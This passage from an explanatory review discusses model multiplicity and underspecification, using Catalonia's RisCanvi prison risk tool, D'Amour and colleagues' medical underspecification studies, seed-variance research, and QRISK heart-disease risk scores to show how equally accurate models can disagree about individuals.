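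They also restricted the weights to zero or more, which is called a monotonicity or direction constraint. Without it, a model can give a harmful factor a negative weight, because factors overlap and the data are noisy. A prisoner's risk score might then rise after they overcome an alcohol problem. With the constraint, progress on a factor never raises the score, though it has no effect if the factor's weight is zero. The constraint also doesn't show that progress on a factor prevents crime. Singh and Castillo argue that prisons should plan rehabilitation with models built to estimate the effects of treatment.

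*Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, a master's project on RisCanvi, found that direction constraints preserved predictive performance, although such constraints could make predictions worse by ruling out real patterns in the data. If this finding holds, a developer can meet a requirement that prisoners and staff would both recognize as reasonable and also rule out some of the competing models.

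### Accuracy and the base rate

About 71% of the people released in 2019 did not reoffend, so a rule that predicts no one will reoffend would be about 71% accurate but would identify no reoffenders. RisCanvi's accuracy was 71.5%. The table compares RisCanvi with SLIM, CatBoost and the lowest-risk policy. CatBoost, which Dribia recommended as a replacement, combines many small decision trees. The lowest-risk policy gives each person the lowest score from a pool of scoring models.

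| Model, on 2019 releases | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | about 71% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| SLIM | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

At these rates, RisCanvi missed about 460 of roughly 545 reoffenders and wrongly flagged about 70 of the other 1,336 people. The lowest-risk policy missed about 170 and wrongly flagged about 370. It identified about 290 more reoffenders but also raised about 300 more false alarms, so the total number of errors hardly changed.

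Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of reoffenders identified + share of non-reoffenders cleared)

RisCanvi correctly identified 15.7% of reoffenders and 94.8% of non-reoffenders. The average of the two, its balanced accuracy, was 55.3%, while any rule that makes the same prediction for everyone scores 50%. Balanced accuracy also makes it easier to compare periods with different rates of reoffending. Between the 2010–2014 releases and those of 2019, the reoffending rate fell from 44% to 29%. RisCanvi's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 71.5%, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.3%. Accuracy rose because the model mostly predicted that people would not reoffend and a smaller share of them did, not because it had improved.

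The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. Dribia Data Research pointed out that prisoners broke the terms of their sentence in the six months after only about 0.5% of assessments, so a model that rated everyone low risk would be about 99.5% accurate. Government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi was right 75% to 80% of the time (*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, 2025). Such a figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome.

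A low base rate also makes most warnings false, even when a model detects most reoffenders. AlgorithmWatch cites official figures from 2014, when RisCanvi rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk and 57% of non-reoffenders as low risk. Yet 82% of the medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of the group reoffended.

Balanced accuracy also contains a value judgement. Because the 2019 releases include about 2.4 times as many non-reoffenders as reoffenders, one missed reoffender lowers balanced accuracy as much as 2.4 false alarms. A prison service that wants a different ratio should set the weights of the two errors directly.

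### A poor model or a cautious cut-off

RisCanvi's high miss rate is partly a policy choice, because officials adjusted the cut-offs after the 2014 report to reduce false positives. Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led RisCanvi's design, told Euronews that those in charge can choose the balance between false positives and false negatives (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*).

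Dribia Data Research used data on about 2,250 people released in 2015 to test the effect of the cut-off. When only a high rating counted as a warning, the full form missed 81.3% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the others. Counting medium ratings too lowered the miss rate to 63.3% and raised the false positive rate to 17.3%. This change reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 67.8%, so an official who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but it raised balanced accuracy from about 56% to 60%.

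A better cut-off probably can't close the whole gap with the new models. In the audit, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher RisCanvi score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, no cut-off can raise balanced accuracy above about 61%. SLIM reached 70%, although on a different group of people, so it seems to rank prisoners better as well as use a different cut-off.

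SLIM and CatBoost had nearly equal balanced accuracy, so Singh and Castillo preferred SLIM, a scoring system that staff can read and that had a smaller gap in false positive rates between groups.

### Agreement among 78 models

Singh and Castillo then looked for other scoring systems that were about as good. They started from ten SLIM solutions, allowed balanced error to rise by up to one percentage point, and searched for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 models with quite different weights.

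On the 2019 releases, self-consistency (the chance that two randomly drawn models agree about a person) averaged 91%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, and the disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold. The models agreed much more than Cooper and colleagues found with random forests on the ProPublica data.

However, the models disagreed about some people much more often than the average suggests. For about 30% of people, at least one model predicted differently from the others, and the published averages imply that two random models agreed about this group only around 70% of the time. The ordinary pool of logistic regressions that Marx and colleagues built from the ProPublica data had an ambiguity of just 10%, so the Catalan pool is not unusually consistent on that measure.

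Singh and Castillo suggest that the way they built the pool may also have raised agreement. They required every model to satisfy the direction constraints and have similar group disparities, which excluded many potential rivals. A developer who would impose those requirements anyway can fairly ignore the excluded models. But unlike Marx and colleagues, Singh and Castillo did not search for the models that conflict most, so their results can't show how many people's predictions at least one acceptable model would reverse.

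The solver also ran out of time in every search, without proving that it had found the best model. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes of each four-hour SLIM run, which suggests that further gains would be small but doesn't rule out a better model. If one exists, the one-point tolerance was measured from the wrong model, and some of the 78 models may not belong in the true Rashomon set.

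### How much models must agree

Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on agreement that depends only on the number of models and their average error. Suppose K models make yes-or-no predictions about a person and r of them are wrong. The other K − r are right, so r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree.

The models' average error determines the total number of mistakes, but the mistakes can fall on the same people or on different ones. If every model is wrong about the same people, the models always agree. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people.

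If ten models are each wrong on 30% of cases and their mistakes are spread evenly, three models are wrong and seven are right about each person. Of the 45 pairs of models, 3 × 7 = 21 then disagree about that person and 24, or 53%, agree. This is the lowest average agreement possible at that error rate.

In general, let μ be K times the average error, which is the average number of models wrong about a person, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then

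average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The δ term is needed because the number of models that are wrong about each person must be a whole number. For two models that each err on 30% of cases, the formula gives a minimum agreement of 40%, which matches the earlier rule that two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. As the number of models grows, the minimum approaches 58%.

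If 78 models each have an error of about 35%, close to SLIM's on the 2019 releases, their average pairwise agreement must be at least about 54%. The observed agreement of 91% is far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. The minimum applies only to the average, so the models can still split evenly on some individuals.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

When the models conflict on a person, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the lowest risk. In yes-or-no terms, RisCanvi would flag a prisoner only if all 78 models predicted reoffending. Each result would still come from one readable scoring system, unlike the result of a majority vote. The direction constraints would also hold, because if progress can't raise any of the 78 scores, it can't raise the lowest.

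Singh and Castillo begin their legal argument with *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should favor the accused. Spain's 1979 prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behavior before release, so uncertainty is part of the legal standard. A high score can keep someone from getting parole, and prisoners seldom have the information or resources to show that an equally good model would have rated them lower. Singh and Castillo compare the policy to an automatic appeal that gives prisoners the result they would have won by objecting successfully.

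The same law can also support an objection to using the lowest of the 78 estimates, because the law calls for a probability and the lowest estimate will tend to understate the risk. A court could instead ask for the best available estimate and then, as a separate step, give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt when deciding how much risk to accept.

Among people released in 2019, the policy missed about 77 more reoffenders than an average SLIM model did and wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people. It is more lenient than the new models but stricter than RisCanvi. Someone who would not have reoffended was over five times as likely to get a warning from the policy as a high rating from RisCanvi.

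The policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%, the highest of the methods that Singh and Castillo compared for resolving conflicts, including a vote and a random choice among the models. But SLIM alone scored 70.0%, and the standard error of either figure is about 1.2 percentage points on a test set of this size. On the training data, the policy scored 73.6%, below SLIM's 75.8%.

The gaps in the training data may explain the reversal. All the non-reoffenders in the data left prison between 2010 and 2014, while about a third of the reoffenders left later. If prisoners or record-keeping changed over the decade, a model could link traits common among recent releases to a higher risk of reoffending. Consistent with this, SLIM's false positive rate rose from 26% in training to 43% on the 2019 releases. A policy that lowers everyone's risk score would partly correct such a bias, whether or not it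 is a good response to multiplicity.

Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the missing non-reoffenders help their policy, but argue that any developer would face the same gap, because it takes the full five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended. Training only on the complete years gave lower accuracy. However, they did not compare the policy with a single model and a higher cut-off, which might correct the same bias more simply.

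The policy also leaves some arbitrariness. One dissenting model out of 78 is enough to clear a prisoner, even though two models picked at random would agree about that person 97% of the time. Adding a model to the pool can remove warnings but never create them, so the number of people flagged depends partly on how long the developer keeps searching. A prison service would have to fix the pool in advance and justify its size. It would also have to put the models on a common scale before using the policy for low, medium and high ratings, because doubling a model's weights and threshold doubles its scores without changing its predictions.

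## Identically trained medical models that behave differently in use

The Catalan models disagreed about people in a single prison system. Medical models that perform equally well on a hospital's current patients can also diverge when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different population. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed that this can happen even to models that differ only in their random seed. Their paper, published in a journal in 2022, is the founding study of underspecification in machine learning.

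They distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns a misleading cue because it improves accuracy on the training data. For example, one neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so it helps to predict cancer in those records, and the most accurate model has to use it. Any well-trained copy will therefore have the same fault, and removing it will lower held-out accuracy.

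With underspecification, a sound model exists among the equally accurate ones, but held-out accuracy isn't enough to identify it. Training may produce the sound model or a faulty one, depending on details such as the random seed. Retraining helps to distinguish this problem from a flaw in the data, where relying on a wrong cue improves accuracy. If the data are flawed, all the retrained copies should fail in much the same way, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure will fail to different degrees.

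### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simplest example in the paper is a standard model of an epidemic. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible and i the share currently infectious. The transmission rate β measures how quickly infectious people infect others, and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

Near the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 4 infectious days gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per day, and a rate of 0.35 with 10 infectious days gives 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 per day. With either pair of values, if one person in a million is infectious at the start, about 1,100 in a million will be four weeks later.

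The peaks are very different. Infections stop growing when di/dt = 0, which happens when s = 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs). Integrating this from the start of the epidemic, when s is about 1 and i about 0, gives

i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD)

At s = 1/(βD), this becomes

peak share infectious = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

| Transmission rate β | Infectious days D | Early growth per day | βD | Peak share infectious |
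|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1 − 1.693/2.0 = 15.3% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1 − 2.253/3.5 = 35.6% |

In a city of a million people, about 153,000 would be infectious at once in the first epidemic and 356,000 in the second. A health service that planned for the first and got the second would need more than twice as many beds as it had planned for.

D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from these equations, so the form of the model was exactly right. They then estimated β and D from the early counts, starting from a guess and improving it step by step. The initial guess for D strongly influenced the forecast, and some forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks orders of magnitude apart. Better early counts would hardly help, because the curves separate only once susceptible people begin to run out. Epidemiologists address this with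 outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

### Copies and stress tests

For larger models, D'Amour and colleagues couldn't work out the competing solutions by hand, so they sampled them:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only the random seed or another small detail of the procedure.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores.
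3. Put every copy through stress tests, which evaluate specific behaviours that the application needs and ordinary held-out testing does not check.

They used three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test measures performance separately for groups within the test data, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new type of camera.
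- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For example, a language model should not judge a sentence about a doctor to be closer to the same sentence about a man than to the one about a woman.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues looked for stress-test scores that varied widely between copies of a model, in ways that held-out scores did not predict and chance could not explain. A low average score on a stress test is not itself a sign of underspecification, since all the copies may share a fault.

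Changing only the seed probably understates the problem, because developers also make many other choices by habit. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested one such choice, the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. They trained pairs of networks to forecast stock-price volatility, using the same starting weights and data order but different optimizers. The paired networks' errors were nearly the same size, but in 11 of 12 comparisons their forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer.

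### Eye scans and skin photographs

The first medical model in the study detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and is intended partly for clinics with few doctors. D'Amour and colleagues took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on retinal images from the United States and India. They made ten versions, each with different random starting weights for fine-tuning.

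They scored each copy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUCs varied more between copies on 287 images from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. A one-sided test of the difference in spread gave p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be rare if the true spreads were equal.

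Two of the copies also differed in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of people given a 10% risk have the disease. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that referred everyone above a fixed risk could therefore send quite different numbers of patients to a specialist, depending on which copy it installed.

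The evidence from skin photographs is much weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and measured their accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight. To see how much variation chance would produce, they shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the spread in accuracy. Only accuracy on type IV, with 798 cases, varied more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). The p-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. In four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues called this analysis exploratory, and it justifies little beyond checking the model on more patients with type IV skin.

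### A thousand genetic scores

Underspecification can also occur in simpler models than neural networks, such as polygenic risk scores, which are weighted sums of genetic variants. Many of these variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists usually sort them into clusters and keep one from each. Which variant they keep may matter only in a new population, as with the choice between two blood measurements that rise and fall together.

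D'Amour and colleagues tested this with data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They built 1,000 linear models to predict the fluid pressure inside the eye, which helps doctors assess the risk of glaucoma. Each model used age, sex, body mass index and 129 genetic variants, one from each of 129 clusters. One model used the variants that a popular software tool selects, and the other 999 used variants picked at random from each cluster. The researchers fitted all the models to data from 82,309 people whom they classified as British by genetic similarity.

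The scores performed about equally well on another 9,662 British people but varied much more on 14,898 non-British people. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The software's own selection was slightly better than the random ones in the British test and no better in the other. The non-British test set was larger, so a small sample can't explain the wider spread.

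Despite the low correlation, accuracy among British patients may still help in choosing a score. The 1,000 scores were nearly tied on that measure, so their order contained little information, but a much less accurate score might well have done worse in both populations.

### Kidney injury and the time of day

The paper's last medical study concerns acute kidney injury, a common and dangerous complication in hospital patients. Every six hours, the model uses a patient's electronic record to predict whether the injury will occur within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, which processes a record in chronological order.

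Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, while those who need closer monitoring have extra samples taken at other hours. The outcome was about equally common at all times of day, at 2.2% to 2.4% of six-hour periods. In periods when staff had taken a creatinine sample, however, the rate was 6.2% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9.2% after 6 p.m. The hour of a test therefore partly reflects how worried the staff were. A model can use the hour to predict well in these hospitals, but the hour may be misleading in a hospital with a different schedule.

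The researchers shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests outside a basic panel. They measured performance on a 100-point scale, where higher scores mean a model catches more true cases with fewer false alarms. For predictions between midnight and 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst versions grew from 1.2 points to 2.0. Some drop in performance was expected, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain real medical information, but the wider gap suggests that the versions depended on these signals to different degrees.

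The effect on individual patients was clearer. The researchers took records with an early-morning creatinine sample and compared two copies of the model that differed only in their seed. When they moved these records to the evening and removed the extra tests, one copy withdrew 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, but only 646 warnings were withdrawn by both. The changes affected less than 1% of the roughly 333,000 samples from those hours, so they would barely change an average over all patients.

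### How much of the variation is luck

The strongest evidence against worrying about random seeds comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

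To test whether the lucky runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the second. Almost all of their advantage came from which images happened to be in the first half.

Jordan turned this into a way to estimate the real variation. If pᵢ is the share of runs that get test case i wrong, then for a large test set of n cases

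variance in test accuracy ≈ variance in true accuracy + (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the variance that would result if each case were an independent coin toss with its own probability of error. Subtracting it left a standard deviation of 0.033 points in true accuracy, compared with 0.149 on the test set. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the comparison with 10,000 runs for each of several settings. In every setting, the variance in true accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

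If a hospital's future patients resemble its past ones, it has little reason to retrain a stable model many times and keep the copy with the highest score. Training was less stable for BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters. Jordan fine-tuned it 1,000 times on a small dataset and found that the copies' true performance had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. When training is this unstable, repeated runs can produce a copy that is also better on new data.

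Jordan's results are also a reason for caution about the retinal study. For a model with two possible answers and well-calibrated votes among its copies, the chance term is about the error rate divided by 2n. With a 10% error rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points on 287 images and 0.4 points on 3,712. This formula does not directly apply to AUC, which D'Amour and colleagues measured, and they used a significance test meant to allow for the different sample sizes. Even so, a difference in spread between test sets of such unequal size is hard to interpret. The two calibration curves are stronger evidence, because the copies diverged only on the new camera.

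Jordan found much more real variation on new kinds of data. The table gives results for 1,000 copies of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Test images | Real standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
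| ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own ImageNet models. Randomly distributed errors could explain the variation among the models on the ordinary test images (p = 0.203 for one type of network and 0.474 for another), but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). Both studies therefore support the view that copies can perform almost equally on images like those they were trained on and differ on other kinds. But Jordan's differences were small even on ImageNet-Sketch, where one would expect to find a pair just over one point apart among 50 copies.

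Equal average accuracy also hides disagreements on individual cases. In a longer version of Jordan's CIFAR-10 training, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. Two runs with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% when Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 in one of them. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but another equally arbitrary seed would have given different answers for some patients.

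### When accuracy carries over to new data

The best general defense of held-out accuracy is that more accurate models usually do better on new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks. In many cases the results fell almost exactly on a line:

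Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the two datasets. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. It accounted for 98.4% in a satellite-image task that used later photographs and results from the worst-performing region. Changing the type of model, its settings, the amount of training data or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. A developer who finds such a line can improve performance on the new data just by improving held-out accuracy, although models usually do worse on the new data than on the held-out data.

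The medical dataset in the study was an exception. The models had to detect tumors in tissue images from breast cancer patients, and the shifted test used images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Staining and imaging methods differ between hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, so the random seed was not its only source. Training with strongly altered versions of the images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

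Miller and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They proved that, in a simple mathematical model, a line appears when the shift is unrelated to the models' particular weaknesses and the noise keeps the same shape. They then added noise to the test photographs. A line accounted for 93% of the variation when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs, but only 44% when the noise was independent at every pixel. A new stain or scanner may likewise alter features that some models rely on and others do not.

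More accurate models can even do worse than less accurate ones when the data shifts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features. A model can use irrelevant features to fit noise in its training data, and its accuracy may barely suffer until those features change. Medical records often contain uncertain diagnoses and many features, so a hospital can't assume that a more accurate model will also do better on shifted data.

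Even where the line holds, it is of limited use for choosing among models with nearly equal accuracy. It fits very well because the models compared span a wide range of accuracy. If ten candidates all score 95% on familiar data, the line predicts the same accuracy for all of them on unfamiliar data, and their actual results can differ only by how far each falls from the line. That distance is small in most ordinary photograph tasks, but it was as much as 45 percentage points in the tissue task.

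### Larger and pretrained models

Pretraining on a large and varied dataset should make a model's behavior depend less on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, and how often two copies gave different answers.

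| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on images with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

BiT was far more accurate on every test, and its copies disagreed with each other at most about half as often, which is a strong argument for using it. But accuracy varied more between copies on two of the three stress tests, so a copy's performance there still depended partly on chance.

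A pretrained model can also pass arbitrary traits on to the models fine-tuned from it. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On many language stress tests, the models fine-tuned from one pretrained version differed systematically from those fine-tuned from another. A hospital that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss this source of variation.

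*nnFoundation* (2026), a study of models for three-dimensional radiology scans, found that large-scale pretraining improved average results on both familiar and shifted clinical data. But a hospital can't tell from an average how much its copy of a model might differ from another. In Miller and colleagues' tissue task, pretraining on ImageNet did not make performance at the new hospital easier to predict from held-out accuracy.

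The effect of size alone is harder to predict. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that models with lower error should disagree less, but that a larger network can also draw more complex boundaries between classes, which leaves more room for disagreement. When the researchers replaced a small image network with a larger one from the same family, accuracy rose by 4.4 points in two of five comparisons and changed by less than one point in the other three. A developer therefore can't count on a larger network to reduce error enough to make the copies agree.

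Language models with many more parameters still vary by seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds. Substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. The models' ability to predict text, which is what training optimizes, was relatively stable. Some of the benchmark differences may be the kind of test-set noise Jordan described. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

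These differences also affect comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added variation between seeds to the kind of calculation that Christodoulou and colleagues used for medical imaging papers. In its simulations, the added variation meant that a new method needed a larger lead before researchers could claim it was better.

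### Choosing a model by stress test

D'Amour and colleagues proposed using stress tests to choose among models with nearly equal held-out accuracy. A hospital might require good calibration on every camera it uses, or warnings that do not depend on when staff draw blood. They advised developers to design tests around such needs rather than rely on a standard benchmark.

Selecting one copy can work better than averaging them all. Averaging usually improves accuracy on familiar data, where every copy is good, but on shifted data it mixes good copies with bad ones. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged their ResNet-50 copies, the combined model did very well on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated images even the average of all 50 was no more accurate than the best single copy.

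A copy can come out ahead by luck, especially when the stress test has only a few hundred cases. To guard against this, the developer can use Jordan's split, ranking the copies on half of the stress-test data and checking whether the leaders stay ahead on the other half. If they don't, the ranking was mostly noise and gives no reason to prefer one copy.

A more basic objection is that developers can test only for the problems they anticipate. A model's performance on one stress test is often a poor guide to its performance on another. In Jordan's ImageNet experiment, the two most closely related shifted test sets were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variation in accuracy on the other. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ganesh (2023) selected image models using several criteria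 together, including fairness and robustness, but the chosen models still varied on problems outside those criteria.

Tests on very narrow subgroups can again be unreliable because they include few cases. Overall accuracy in Ganesh's 65 face-image models ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those two percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the wide gap may reflect a difference of only five photographs. A developer who needs to compare models on such a group should collect more cases first.

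Developers can also build a requirement into training. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day, and it scored 36.8 on held-out data, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 original versions. This fits their argument that a sound model need not be less accurate when underspecification is the problem. But the researchers could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other parts of the record reveal it. They would have to repeat the time-shift test to learn whether the new model's warnings still depended on the hospital's schedule.

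The result of a stress test applies only to the model that was tested, because running the same training code again may produce a model that fails. A hospital that retrains its model on newer records therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the held-out score has not changed.

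## Heart disease risk scores in English general practice

When developers fit a simple equation to millions of medical records, the random seed hardly matters, but the result still depends on what they choose to include. English general practitioners (GPs) use such an equation, QRISK, to help decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Three studies from the University of Manchester compared QRISK with alternatives that performed about equally well across the population. Many patients' estimated risks changed enough to affect whether they would be offered a statin.

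### From a risk to a prescription

QRISK estimates the probability that a person will develop coronary heart disease or have a stroke or mini-stroke within ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle developed the current version, QRISK3, from the records of 7.89 million people at 981 general practices (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). None of them had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start. The separate equations for women and men use about 20 risk factors, including age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, ethnicity and local deprivation.

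The equations are Cox models, in which each risk factor multiplies a person's hazard, the rate at which similar people fall ill. If S₀ is the share of people at baseline risk who stay free of disease for ten years, and m is the person's combined multiplier, then

ten-year risk = 1 − S₀^m

If S₀ is 0.98 and m is 5, for example, the risk is 9.6%. Adding a factor that raises the hazard by 10% increases m to 5.5 and the risk to 10.5%.

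That small change would take the patient across the treatment threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service, and its *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) tells doctors to offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a common statin, daily to people with a QRISK3 risk of 10% or more. The benefit of taking a statin does not jump at 10%. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, NICE estimated that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk took a statin, about 20 of them would avoid heart disease or a stroke over ten years, which is 40% of the 50 expected cases. If the proportion is the same at higher risks, statins would prevent about four more cases per 1,000 people treated for each extra percentage point of risk.

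As with RisCanvi, accuracy is a poor guide here because fewer than 10% of people fall ill within ten years. Researchers usually report the C statistic, which is similar to AUC and measures how often, in a pair of people, the one with the higher predicted risk falls ill first. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3 on 2.67 million people at 328 other practices and found a C statistic of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men.

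### Adding risk factors in stages

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues tested how much a patient's predicted risk depends on the model developers' choices. They used the records of 3,855,660 patients at 392 practices and held out 200,000 women and 200,000 men for comparison. Their first model used the same risk factors as QRISK2, the risk score GPs then used, and each later model added something that earlier research had linked to heart disease.

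The table covers people whose predicted risk was 9–10% under the first model. For each later model, it gives the range containing the middle 95% of their predicted risks.

| Model | Women's risks | Men's risks | C statistic (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: QRISK2's risk factors | 9–10% | 9–10% | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| B: QRISK3's risk factors | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| C: adds alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart, and many appointments or prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% | 0.87 / 0.84 |
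| D: adds the calendar date | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| E: adds the region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| F: model E with missing measurements filled in differently | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% | 0.87 / 0.85 |

The C statistic barely changed, but some predicted risks halved and others rose by more than half. The usual confidence interval would not have shown these changes, because it accounts for sampling variation but takes the choice of risk factors as given. For women in this group, it ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average. Among both women and men, 57% of those with a risk of 10–11% under model A fell below the statin threshold under model F, and 29% of those at 9–10% reached or exceeded it.

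The calendar date made the most difference. Cardiovascular disease became less common during the study, and the hazard fell by about 4% a year. At that rate, a person who entered the records in 2015 had about half the hazard of a similar person who entered in 1998. A model without the date averages over the whole period, so it will tend to overestimate risk for recent patients. Pate and colleagues applied models A and F to people registered in January 2016 and scaled the results up to England. Of about 6.7 million people at or above the threshold under model A, 3.8 million would fall below it under model F.

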